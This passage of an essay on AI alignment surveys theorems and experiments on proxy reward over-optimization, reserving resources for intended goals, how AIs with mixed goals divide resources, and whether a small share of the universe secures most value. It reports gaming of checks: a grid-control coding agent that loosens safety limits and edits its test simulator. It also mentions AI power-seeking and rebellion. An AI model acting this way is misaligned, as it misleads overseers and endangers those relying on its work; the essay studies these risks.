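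The division by p reflects a need for backup plans. A designer could describe one safe outcome in detail, but the agent might not be able to reach it. The designer then has to supply about 1/p alternatives, and each one takes some information to specify.

Suppose V† is 0.5 and v is 0.001, so D is about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being within reach, the proxy must carry at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is an ordinary size for a dataset. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because they think safe outcomes are much rarer than these numbers imply. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. These magnitudes are informal estimates, and how much the theorem matters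 in practice depends on them.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes form clusters, and all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. They argue that this may not help much, since p stays the same if the outcomes in a cluster tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the second version still assumes that different clusters have independent rewards. Someone who accepts Katja Grace's comparison between learning values and learning faces would reject that assumption, because a trained system picks up patterns that connect cases that look different.

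A proxy that works well for a less capable agent can be disastrous when a stronger one optimizes it. Suppose an agent starts out equally likely to follow any of the best uninformed policies, and optimization then shifts probability toward those with higher proxy reward. If R̂(π) is the expected proxy reward of policy π, the new probabilities are proportional to e^(λR̂(π)), where λ is the optimization pressure. For small λ, the change in true value is approximately λ times the covariance between proxy reward and true reward among the starting policies, so light pressure helps if the two tend to rise together there. Heavy pressure concentrates the probability on whichever policy has the highest proxy reward, even if the proxy is badly wrong about that policy.

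Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". They prove that for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy carrying no more than that many bits beats the contemporary value at some level of pressure. The only condition is that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down sections when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. An incompetent agent could hardly have done this, but limiting capability also limits how much good an agent can do. Marklund and colleagues would like systems that keep learning what people want while working.

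### How similar is similar enough?

Developers might instead test an AI's values against human ones before giving it any power. Cross and colleagues, who show that very rare disagreements can be disastrous in continuous worlds, also study a world with a finite number N of states. The developers guarantee that the AI's values differ from human values on at most a fraction β of the states. If people don't consider any state perfect, a proxy that leads to the worst possible outcome can pass this test whenever β is at least 1/N, which means whenever the test allows an error on even one state.

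One example is a railway junction with two switches and therefore four states. People value the states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. An AI can agree with people on the first three states but value the crash at 1. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, so a test of whether the AI shares people's values would have to rule out disagreements as rare as one in a million.

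The requirement is looser if people would be completely satisfied with many different states. If they consider n states perfect, and their values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy can pass only when

**β ≥ (n + 1)/N**

The proxy has to misjudge every perfect state as well as overrate a terrible one, because otherwise some optimizers would settle on a perfect state. If 30% of states are perfect, a proxy that misjudges only 20% of all states can't be catastrophic in this sense, although it might still lead some optimizers to a bad result. This favors people with satiable views, who would be content with a wide range of futures.

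For continuous worlds, the theorem's proof constructs a proxy that nearly matches human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state. Narrowing the spike lets the proxy pass a stricter test, but an unlimited optimizer still ends up at the tip. Cross and colleagues concede that such a proxy is unnatural. Assuming that simpler value functions are more probable doesn't settle how likely training is to produce it, because simplicity depends on the language used to write the functions down, and the choice of language can make the probability arbitrarily high or low.

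They prefer AI designs that optimize less. A "quantilizer" picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best. If the spike covers 0.01% of the options and the quantilizer draws from the top 1%, its chance of hitting the spike is at most 1%, while an unlimited maximizer hits it every time.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, discusses when maximizing a proxy is harmful. Cross and colleagues report that Neth has a different objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which is that it covers too few proxies. A proxy can respond to everything people care about and still be simpler than their actual values. Cross and colleagues follow this suggestion and study proxies that increase with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Maximizing such a proxy at least leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which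 no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. But it can lead to any point on the frontier, including the one people like least. For example, a restaurant AI that is scored on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may serve as many meals as possible without satisfying any customers.

Giving a goal some weight in the proxy does not by itself reserve any resources for it. In the example of goods and environment, suppose the minimum for the environment is −10 and the proxy is x + 0.5y. Each unit of damage still produces a unit of goods, so the robot gains 0.5 from every trade and ends in the same terrible state as before.

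### Rise and fall in experiments

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true reward, which researchers normally can't observe. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained proxies on its preferences, optimized against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gold score first rose with the square root of K and then leveled off or declined. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model's behavior and the original model's, a measure of how far optimization has moved the model.

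Recent experiments show the same pattern with other kinds of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on rubrics, lists of criteria for grading an answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when gold peaked at 31.2%. The proxy then rose to 72% while gold declined, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. Gold therefore fell to about 28%, so the model lost roughly a tenth of its peak performance over the last 360 or so of its 600 training steps. The decline was steeper on science questions, where gold fell 22 points from its peak.

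*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies robot control with a planner that generates possible sequences of actions, scores them with a reward model learned from preferences, and favors those with high scores. The experiments varied how strongly the planner favored high scores, with 10 to 20 runs per setting. Favoring them more strongly reduced true performance on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, it maintained or improved performance on every task but one, which suggests that the learned scores were mainly responsible for the declines. A scorer trained on only 300 human labels deteriorated fastest. In one drawer-opening run, a planner using a scorer trained on 500 labels lifted the robot's hand into a region that the training data did not cover.

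Training the proxy on more data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they let the proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score at any level of optimization grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that developers should let K grow only about as fast as log M, or they risk over-optimizing.

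Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. If the proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and optimizing it does no harm. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues (2025) identified conditions under which the true reward improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. The measured losses are also modest compared with those in the theorems. A medical model that drops from 31% to 28% is worse but still useful. But the experiments test much weaker optimizers than the theorems describe, so they can't show how far the decline would eventually go.

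### Fencing off a share

The theorems and experiments share an assumption that matters a great deal for a split future: the proxy can draw on every resource. Return to the economy with 10 units to divide between goods and environment, and suppose that a fraction s is reserved for the environment and the robot cannot touch it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem still applies, and the robot still pushes the environment to its minimum. But the minimum is now 10s, which leaves 10(1 − s) for goods:

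**U(s) = (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁽¹⁻ˢ⁾) + (1 − 2⁻¹⁰ˢ)**

| Reserved fraction s | Final goods | Final environment | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fence, minimum −10 | 20 | −10 | −1,022 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1.94 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from keeping the environment from falling below zero. The reserve adds a smaller but substantial amount, and reserving 20% gives the person 90% of the best possible utility.

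With more resources, a smaller fraction is enough for someone whose needs are limited. If the economy had 1,000 units instead of 10, a 1% reserve would provide 10 units of environmental health, which is worth 0.999 out of 1. Someone who valued only the environment, and valued it linearly, would get 1% of the best possible value in either economy.

In terms of the formula for W, if r can't fall below some worst level m, the fence guarantees

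**W ≥ s·q + (1 − s)·m**

If the proxy's share can't do harm, m is 0, and the future is worth at least s·q no matter how wrong the proxy is or how hard the optimizer pursues it.

The fence also lowers the minimum amount of information required in Marklund and colleagues' theorem. Suppose it guarantees a true reward of 0.3 in every outcome, so that v rises from 0.001 to about 0.3. With the threshold still at 0.5, D falls from 4 bits to about 0.13, and the minimum falls by the same factor of about 30. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so this doesn't prove that so little information would be enough. But if people would be satisfied with a true reward of 0.3, the fence alone would provide it.

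A reserve grows with the total, unlike the remedy of holding omitted attributes at their current levels. Suppose the robot expands the economy from 10 units to 1,000 while keeping the environment at 5. The person in the example still gets about 98% of the best possible utility, but someone whose utility was linear in the environment alone would get 0.5%. Similarly, an AI that left Earth exactly as it is and took the rest of the universe would meet this kind of constraint while preserving only a tiny share of the total.

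The fence has to withstand the optimizer, which would score higher if it took the reserve. It also has to keep out side effects, such as pollution from the goods, and enclose the whole intended goal rather than only the part that the proxy omits. Suppose people want conscious beings who make discoveries, and the proxy counts only discoveries. If half the galaxies contain unconscious machines that make discoveries and the other half contain conscious beings who never make any, then half of the universe has gone to consciousness, which the proxy omitted. But for someone who values only discoveries made by conscious beings, q and r are both 0, and so is the value of the whole.

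## Would an optimizer with mixed goals actually divide its resources?

People would not need to reserve part of the universe for themselves if the AI wanted to give them a share. Training might leave an AI caring about both the intended goal and a proxy. Such a "half-aligned" AI may use all of its resources well, or none, rather than the half one might expect. We can't predict much about the split from the weight of each goal until we know how quickly its returns diminish and what scale makes the two goals comparable.

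### Two linear goals

Suppose the AI chooses the share s that maximizes

**w·f(s) + (1 − w)·g(1 − s)**

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the intended goal in the AI's decisions. (It is unrelated to W, the value of the whole future.) The AI's score on the intended goal is f(s), and its score on the proxy, which gets the remaining resources, is g(1 − s).

If both goals are linear, then f(s) = a·s and g(1 − s) = b·(1 − s), where a and b are the returns per unit of resources. Moving one unit from the proxy to the intended goal changes the total by w·a − (1 − w)·b. This amount doesn't depend on how much the intended goal already has, so the AI sets s to 1 if it is positive and to 0 if it is negative. When a equals b, an intended goal with a weight of 51% gets all the resources, and one with a weight of 49% gets none.

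*Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026) proves a result that applies to weighted sums like this one, whatever options the agent has. For almost every choice of weights, options that tie for best overall also tie on each goal. With two goals, the exceptions are at most a countable set of weight ratios. The linear example has exactly one, at w·a = (1 − w)·b, where the AI is indifferent between all divisions and so has no reason to prefer an even one.

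The theorem allows either a compromise or an extreme. Which one results depends on the shape of the Pareto frontier on a graph of the two goals' scores. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the scores can reach any point on a frontier that bulges outward, given the right weights. If the frontier bends inward, the agent always chooses one of the two ends.

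All-or-nothing choices are not always a mistake. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One rewards each turn spent on a square to the left, and the other each turn on a square to the right. The robot goes to the square whose reward is slightly more likely to be correct and stays there forever. Someone who cares about only one of the rewards, and thinks it equally likely to be the more or the less probable one, should approve of this policy in advance, even though it looks like a typical case of Goodhart's law. A robot that moves back and forth between the squares wastes turns in the middle. Armstrong thinks we fear such policies because we suspect that the reward we really want is complicated and will get the lower probability, or because our preferences aren't linear.

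### Diminishing returns

With even mildly diminishing returns, Armstrong's robot keeps returning to both squares. The simplest case is logarithmic, where doubling a goal's resources always adds the same amount to its score. The AI then maximizes w·ln(s) + (1 − w)·ln(1 − s). At the best division, the last unit of resources must add equally to both terms:

**w/s = (1 − w)/(1 − s), so s = w**

In this case, each goal's share of the resources equals its weight. An AI would choose the same division if it raised each goal's resources to the power of that goal's weight and maximized the product of the results. A standard solution to bargaining problems uses a similar product.

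Logarithms belong to a family of functions, x^(1−η)/(1−η), in which η measures how quickly returns diminish. The function is linear at η = 0 and becomes logarithmic as η approaches 1. If both goals have the same η, setting the marginal returns equal gives

**s/(1 − s) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/η)**

| Weight w of intended goal | Share if linear (η = 0) | Share at η = 0.5 | Share at η = 1 | Share at η = 2 |
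|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 0 | 1.2% | 10% | 25% |
| 40% | 0 | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| 50% | any | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The faster returns diminish, the closer the division is to even. When returns are nearly linear, the goal with less weight gets very little. At η = 0.1, a goal with 40% of the weight gets less than 2% of the resources. Economists who estimate η for people's own consumption mostly find values somewhat above 1. At η = 1.5, a goal with 1% of the weight would get about 4.5% of the resources, but an AI's goals may not resemble human consumption.

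These curves describe the AI's goals, not the moral view people use to judge the result. Someone with a linear moral view may still want the AI to have sharply diminishing returns. If the intended goal has a weight of 1%, it gets about 900 times as many resources at η = 2 as at η = 0.5. But if the intended goal has most of the weight, that person would prefer a linear AI, which would give that goal everything.

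Returns can also increase. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* calls an agent concave if each extra unit of a resource matters less to it and convex if each extra unit matters more. Suppose the AI maximizes w·s² + (1 − w)·(1 − s)². With equal weights, an even split scores 0.25 and either extreme scores 0.5, so the AI again gives everything to one goal. According to the essay, it is hard to build an agent that cares about several things if each has increasing returns, because one will tend to outgrow the others.

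A convex agent is also dangerous to share resources with. In one of the essay's stories, such an agent controls the whole Earth except for one house, whose owner can destroy the accessible universe. The agent's utility doubles with each extra unit of resources, so it attacks the house even though the attack has only a 1 in 80 billion chance of success. Commenters pointed out that an agent with this attitude to risk would almost certainly gamble away its resources long before it controlled a planet.

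### Weights need a common scale

A utility function has no natural unit, so a weight w of 1% on the intended goal, or a description such as "half aligned by weight", has meaning only relative to a chosen scale for the two goals. If the AI counted each unit of the intended goal as 100 instead of 1, the effect would be the same as multiplying the ratio w/(1 − w) by 100. With equal linear returns and a weight of 1%, that change would take the intended goal from receiving no resources to receiving all of them.

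On one possible scale, each goal scores 0 at its worst outcome and 1 at its best. Armstrong recommends some rescaling of this sort but notes that every standard method introduces distortions. The choice of scale matters a lot when one goal is much easier to satisfy than the other.

Suppose an AI divides 20 billion galaxies between an intended goal, weighted at 1%, and a proxy, weighted at 99%. Its score on the intended goal is 1 − e^(−y), where y is the number of galaxies it allocates to that goal, so five galaxies give more than 99% of the maximum. Its score on the proxy rises linearly with the number of galaxies allocated to the proxy. If the proxy scores one point per galaxy, allocating the first galaxy to the intended goal adds less than 0.01 to the weighted total and lowers the proxy's contribution by 0.99, so the AI allocates nothing to the intended goal. If the proxy's score instead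 runs from 0 to 1 over all 20 billion galaxies, the AI allocates about 19 galaxies to the intended goal.

If the 0-to-1 scale and the 1% weight stay the same, but the intended goal is linear and the proxy is easy to satisfy, the AI gives the proxy about 28 galaxies and the intended goal all the others. The same weight can therefore give the intended goal one billionth of the universe or almost all of it, depending on which goal takes few resources to satisfy.

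The split can also depend on how hard each goal is to achieve. Armstrong expects an AI to neglect hard goals, such as making people's lives really flourish, in favor of easier ones, such as raising a variable that is supposed to record flourishing. Suppose each unit of real flourishing takes 100 times as many resources as an equal increase in the variable. With linear returns, real flourishing needs a weight above 99% to get any resources. With logarithmic returns, its difficulty makes no difference, because dividing output by 100 only subtracts a constant from the score. At η = 2, the AI devotes more resources to real flourishing because it is harder, so a weight of 1% is enough to get it about half the resources.

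### Would an AI's goals have diminishing returns?

The essay on concave and convex agents gives a general reason to expect diminishing returns. An agent takes the best opportunities first, and good ones run out. But developers sometimes amplify rewards for small improvements so that an AI keeps learning after the easy gains, which could push its goals toward increasing returns. The essay leaves open which influence will be stronger. The argument for diminishing returns is also weaker for goals that an AI can pursue by copying one arrangement of matter, since the billionth paperclip can be worth as much to it as the first.

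Developers could try to train for diminishing returns directly. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose doing so whatever an AI's final goals turn out to be. Their example is an AI that prefers a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. They want such an AI because people could afford to pay it not to rebel.

This kind of risk aversion makes an AI divide its resources between goals only if it has diminishing returns on each goal separately. An AI that wants only paperclips can have sharply diminishing returns and still spend everything on paperclips. An AI with two goals might add up its linear scores and apply diminishing returns only to the sum. When outcomes are certain, whatever maximizes the sum also maximizes any increasing function of it, so this AI still gives everything to one goal.

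Thornley and MacAskill discuss a related problem with paying AIs in "points", a score that developers control. Training might make an AI risk-averse in points but leave it close to linear in something else it wants, such as paperclips. They therefore recommend paying with real resources, which an AI can turn into almost anything. They argue that if the AI is rational and well informed, learning to be risk-averse in real resources should change its underlying goals too.

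Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested how well language models learn risk aversion. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always given the description. They then tested the models on decisions in changed formats, such as describing probabilities in words instead of numbers or letting the model allocate a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu. On four groups of these tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked answers or pairs of answers. On the two Gemma models, the simpler methods did as well or better.

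In the free-allocation test, models trained on worked answers or pairs often put their whole budget into the gamble. One character-trained Gemma model was instead too cautious in every test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. The results suggest that developers can teach models diminishing returns but can't yet control them precisely. The allocation test also had models divide money between a safe and a risky use, not between two final goals.

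### Other routes to a division

Even an AI with linear goals can divide its resources between them if the resources differ in kind or place. It should give a parcel to the intended goal whenever w·a exceeds (1 − w)·b, where w is the weight on the intended goal, and a and b are the parcel's productivity for the intended goal and the proxy. Suppose a tenth of all galaxies are five times as productive for the intended goal as for the proxy, while the rest are equally productive for both. With a weight of 30%, the intended goal gets that tenth, since 0.3 × 5 is more than 0.7. With a weight of 10%, it gets nothing, since 0.1 × 5 is less than 0.9.

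Sometimes one use of resources serves both goals. Suppose one kind of society achieves 70% of what is possible for the intended goal and 70% for the proxy. If both goals are linear, an AI that gives the intended goal a weight between 30% and 70% will fill every galaxy with that society. No parcel then belongs to either goal, so s no longer has a clear meaning, but the intended goal gets 70% rather than the 50% it would get from an even split. Armstrong expects the worst outcomes when serving one goal damages the other, because a small change in the weights can then move the AI from one extreme to the other.

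A rule can also reserve a share of resources for the intended goal, like the fence around the environment in the earlier example. Armstrong treats forced "fairness" between possible goals as a second-best remedy when people expect the AI to give the right goal too little probability. Such a rule protects the intended goal even if its weight is tiny or nobody has found a good common scale for the goals. But it works only if the AI can't get around it.

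### A mind made of several motives

The calculations so far assume that an AI adds up its goals in one fixed formula. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed, describes a messier mind. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) explains human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, if a person feels rewarded when a friend smiles, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend.

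In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner applies this picture to AI. He expects an AI to learn many values by default and doesn't think all of them need to match human ones. In his view, an AI that strongly values both protecting people and making paperclips, and still does after reflection, will do both. Turner adds that compromise can require little sacrifice. Someone who wants bananas and apples can buy both on one trip and pay for the fuel once. Similarly, giving human-compatible values half the weight may reduce what an AI could achieve by its other values by less than half.

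However, a motive must be strong enough to survive. Turner gives the example of a person who avoids spiders, decides the habit is silly, and gets rid of it through exposure therapy. An AI might remove a weak concern for people in the same way. He also doubts that a motive's strength is a single number, because a motive may dominate in one situation and be inactive in another. An AI with such motives has no fixed w until it has worked out how to reconcile them.

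The argument is weak on how a mind would reconcile its goals. Nate Soares, in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, objects that the result depends heavily on how the mind resolves its conflicts. For example, many people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one but could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care more about distant people, or less about nearby ones. Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by asking how many diamonds will result would not adopt a new goal that produces none. That is a good argument that a strong motive would survive, but it doesn't show that training would produce one or how large a share of the resources it would keep.

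Turner expects many such minds to eventually maximize a single utility function, and then the weights and curves matter again. He thinks an agent that cared about dogs and diamonds would reject any function if it foresaw that maximizing it would fill half the universe with degenerate imitations of dogs and half with imitations of diamonds. A critic replied that the agent might mistakenly choose a bad function, or choose one that suited its own values but not ours. Competition might also force it to become a maximizer before it was ready.

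The same critic made the more basic objection that even if one of an AI's motives concerns people, it may have to be for exactly the right thing, or people could end up in a dystopia. Training meant to produce a love of diamonds might instead teach an AI to like glittering objects or being near diamonds. The AI would then devote a share of resources to that motive, but q, the value-efficiency of that share, could still be close to 0. Turner himself warns that an agent trained to care about evaluations of diamonds does not care about diamonds.

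Turner answers that ordinary motives tolerate errors. A person can lose one of the many habits that make them seek out candy, such as salivating at the word, and still value candy. He also argues that correctly aligning some of an AI's motives is much easier than aligning all of them. But he grants that the outcome for people might be very sensitive to how the AI's concern for them affects its decisions, and that getting this right could be very hard. If an AI has mixed motives, then, developers have to align fewer of them, but not necessarily less accurately.

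### A universe with a wall

In another thought experiment, by Turner, the division is certain from the start. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes a universe in two halves, with people on the left and an AI on the right. People give the AI a goal once, and after that nothing in either half can affect the other. For both people and the AI, the value of the universe is the sum of the values of its halves.

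The wall removes the usual reason for an AI to seize power over people, because the AI can't take their resources and they can't switch it off. If the AI chooses actions for their causal effects, it has no reason to threaten them either, although Turner notes that some other theories of rational choice might recommend threats even across the wall. The AI may still seek power within its own half, where it can acquire matter and protect itself, but nobody is there to disempower.

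Giving the AI the right goal is still a problem, because an incomplete proxy will lead it away from what people wanted, human values are hard to specify, and training may produce a different goal from the one its designers chose. Turner expects most mistakes to leave the right half merely worthless, because an AI would need a fairly accurate concept of people to create and harm them, though he acknowledges that it could simulate and torture people. A commenter pointed out that the wall also makes one part of alignment harder, because people can't observe the AI's behavior and correct it.

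The wall fixes s at 0.5, so for someone with a linear view, the AI's goal still matters as much as everything people do on their own side. Another commenter objected that the stakes seem low only to people who care little about the right half. Turner answered that an AI that can't kill you is clearly less dangerous than one that can. For someone who cares only about the civilization on the left, the wall removes almost all of the danger.

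## Does a small share of resources secure most of the value?

In Turner's thought experiment, the wall leaves people with half of everything. An AI with mixed goals might leave them much less, such as 1% of the galaxies or a single galaxy. Suppose people use their share as well as possible and the AI uses the rest for things that are neither good nor bad. The value of the future then depends only on how value grows with resources. Moral views differ so much on this that a single galaxy could provide most of the possible value or almost none of it.

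### Why one solar system might be enough

Common-sense utopia, a happy and free society of a hundred billion people, needs only one of the roughly 10²² stars within reach. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) compares a guarantee of this society with a gamble that has a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of an even better future. Forethought's researchers report that, by their common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify the gamble.

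On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, someone who refuses to trade common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, shows only that they value common-sense utopia at more than 0.001. If they consider it mostly-great, they must also refuse the trade when the chance is 50%.

In a 2025 online symposium on the value of the future, one participant still wanted to refuse a more attractive version of the gamble, with a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who refuses it because of the value at stake must think the larger society is less than ten times as good as the smaller one, which contradicts a linear view.

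But people may have other reasons for turning the gamble down. If either gamble fails, everyone alive today dies. Another participant liked common-sense utopia because it preserves the lives of existing people, most of whom have goals that don't take many resources. Someone with that concern might reject the gamble even if they thought a civilization twenty times larger was twenty times better.

One can also argue for giving satiable views a small share even if nobody holds them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine that advanced AI makes the world so rich that 5% of its output could pay every person $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare and entertainment. They estimate that the world economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. The case for such a payment would be stronger than it is now, because the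 payment would buy more and take a smaller share of output.

Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about foreign aid. It hardly matters whether a poor country gives away 0.1% of its income or nothing. But if a country were so rich that 0.1% could give everyone in the world an excellent life, the difference between 0.1% and nothing would be enormous, while the difference between 1% and 10% might matter little. They conclude that in a very rich world, preventing a complete lack of generosity matters more than raising its average level. They call this goal "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

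They give several reasons for it. Many people alive today have wants that go unmet only because resources are scarce, so they would prefer such a future. For anyone who thinks a satiable moral view might be correct, it is also a precaution that uses few resources. And people who want to be generous, or at least not to be jerks, have little excuse for refusing to give up so little. The argument covers only values that nobody directly opposes and that compete with others only for resources. It shows that withholding a small share would be a mistake, but not that a small share would satisfy everyone.

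### One galaxy in twenty billion

On a linear view, value is proportional to resources, so a small share of resources secures almost none of the possible value. The Milky Way is only one of 20 billion reachable galaxies. On this view, a one-in-a-billion chance of an ideal society throughout the reachable universe would therefore be better than a guarantee of one throughout the Milky Way.

A simple curve makes it possible to compare the two kinds of view:

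**V = s/(s + k)**

Here V is the value of the future, s is the share of resources, and k is the share at which value reaches half its maximum. If k is 10⁻¹¹, reaching half the maximum value requires about a fifth of a galaxy. The last column of the table uses a much smaller k, chosen so that one solar system is worth 0.8, the figure Forethought used for common-sense utopia.

| Share s | Linear view, V = s | k = 10⁻¹¹ | k = 2.5 × 10⁻²³ |
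|---|---|---|---|
| One solar system (10⁻²²) | 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.8 |
| The Milky Way (5 × 10⁻¹¹) | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.83 | almost 1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.999999999 | almost 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

On the linear view, raising the share from 1% to 50% makes the future fifty times as good. With k at 10⁻¹¹, it adds about a billionth to the future's value. People with these two views could therefore disagree about whether a split future was a catastrophe, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

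In the top row, where k is 10⁻¹¹, a single galaxy is worth 0.83 but a single solar system is worth almost nothing, so believing in a limit is not enough to make common-sense utopia a success. A participant in the symposium similarly argued that even if value eventually levels off, some achievable futures could be many orders of magnitude better than the one we should expect, provided that the limit is high enough. The participant who had proposed the gambles agreed, but replied that people usually believe in a limit because of common-sense intuition. On that intuition, common-sense utopia is more than halfway to the limit, so the limit must be very low by cosmic standards.

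Another participant objected to any curve that levels off. If the good of everyone is not the sum of what is good for each person, who counts for less? Forethought describes a view that partly answers this question. Bounded total utilitarianism first adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weight and then applies a curve to the total:

**V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)**

Each vᵢ is one person's wellbeing, and f always increases but never passes a fixed limit. Swapping two people's wellbeing leaves the total unchanged, so no one is singled out. But another happy person adds less to a crowded world than to an empty one, and the objector would probably still consider that unfair.

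### A limit on what?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that on most bounded views, which put an upper limit on value, a small share of resources doesn't secure much of the value either. This depends largely on what the limit applies to, and they consider the value of the universe as a whole the most natural candidate. The universe may be infinite, and Forethought thinks that a universe so much larger than the part we can observe very likely contains a vast number of alien civilizations. Humanity could then change the total value only slightly. Over such a small range, any smooth curve relating resources to value is nearly a straight line, so a small share of the resources would secure only a similarly small share of the value humanity could add.

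Suppose that everything outside our influence contains a million times as much good as humanity could ever add, and that the value of a total amount of good s is s/(s + k). Achieving 1% of humanity's potential contribution would then secure at most 1.000001% of the value humanity could add, whatever k is. A view on which value has an upper limit can therefore give almost the same answers as a linear one.

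Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved that many views that don't simply add up everyone's wellbeing still rank outcomes as additive views do if a large enough population exists whatever we do. Their introductory example has ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 1. Someone who cares only about average wellbeing would rather raise all of them to 2 than create any number of new people at 1.5, because the new people could never bring the average above 1.5.

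A view that values only average wellbeing seems indifferent to population size, but it becomes sensitive to it if there is also a far larger background population whose average wellbeing is 1. Raising the ten billion people to 2 adds ten billion units of wellbeing, which hardly changes the overall average. Each new person at 1.5 is half a unit above the background average. More than twenty billion new people would therefore raise the overall average more than the improvement would, as long as they remained few compared with the background population.

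Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least much larger than the present human population, because it can include past people and animals as well as distant aliens. That may be enough to make value nearly linear for choices about the people alive today. But a civilization spread across 20 billion galaxies could contain far more minds than have ever lived on Earth, so the claim that value is nearly linear over everything humanity could do depends on there being a huge number of aliens. If there were none, and the value of the universe had a low upper limit, each extra share of resources would add noticeably less value than the last, and a small share could secure most of the value.

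A more reliable way to give small shares a high value is to limit the value of the difference that humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. Philosophers call this a difference-making view. The limit has to be low, because if value began to level off only at ten thousand times the resources in the reachable universe, it would be almost linear over the resources we could use. But Forethought notes that if the limit were so low that our present civilization was already close to it, surviving to build a larger one would add little, and much of the case for caring about the long-term future would disappear.

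### The price of counting only our own difference

Difference-making views can violate stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Preferring the dominated gamble seems irrational if the aim is to make the universe as good as possible.

For example, suppose the universe without humanity is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Humanity has two options, A and B, and the table shows the value each would add and the resulting total.

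| | If the rest is worth 0 | If the rest is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | adds 21, total 21 | adds 1, total 11 |
| Option B | adds 10, total 10 | adds 10, total 20 |

Option A gives an even chance of a total value of 11 or 21, and option B an even chance of 10 or 20. A is at least as likely as B to reach any given total. But suppose that a difference-making view values humanity's contribution d at d/(d + 1), which can never exceed 1. Suppose also that A contributes 21 if the rest of the world is worth 0 and 1 if it is worth 10, while B contributes 10 in either case. A then averages 0.73 and B averages 0.91, so the view favors B. A's contribution of 21 is worth only slightly more than B's 10, while its contribution of 1 is worth much less.

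Forethought counts this as a major problem, and it is one for anyone who wants to measure the impartial goodness of the universe. A defender could reply that the view is about what people's own civilization achieves. People can care about that, just as parents can care about how their own children's lives go without ranking every child in the world. On this interpretation, it isn't irrational to prefer B, because the preference isn't based on the total.

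A defender could also point out that the conflict arises only when an option's contribution depends on what exists elsewhere. If A added 11 in both cases and B added 10 in both, the view would favor A. But this reply is limited, because the difference humanity makes by settling a galaxy depends on whether aliens would otherwise have used it well, which nobody knows.

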